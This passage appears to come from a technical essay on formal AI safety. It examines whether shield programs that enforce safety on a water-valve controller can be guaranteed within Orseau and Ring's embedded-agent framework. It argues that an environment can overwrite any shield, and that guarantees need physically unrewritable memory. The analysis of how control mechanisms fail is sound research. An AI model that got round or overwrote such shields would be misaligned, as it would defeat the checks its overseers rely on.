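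A shield would fit this framework if $\pi_t$ included the water level and the utility were 1 until the first violation and 0 afterwards. With positive weights, a program would then reach the highest possible value only if the probability of a violation was zero. But the definition selects the best program even if every program is unsafe. Orseau and Ring also give no method for finding the best program. A value calculated from $\rho$ is only as reliable as $\rho$, which they admit they "greatly lack insight into". *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) adds that the framework has no equation for computing $\rho$, because it makes no assumption about what the agent observes.

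A safety game doesn't need exact probabilities because it requires safety against every move in its model. This doesn't work if the model allows the environment to do anything to the agent's program. Orseau and Ring observe that for every learning agent, some environment always gives that agent a reward of 0 and every other agent a reward of 1. Likewise, for every shield program, some environment recognizes the program and overwrites it, so no shield program is safe in every environment.

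The guarantee holds again if $\rho$ gives probability zero to any change in certain bits of the initial program, and if those bits can still control the valve. An engineer could then store the shield's table in those bits and use the ordinary proof. This is Schneider's isolation requirement, written as a property of the environment. The engineer needs some physical reason to believe it holds, such as a memory chip that can't be rewritten.
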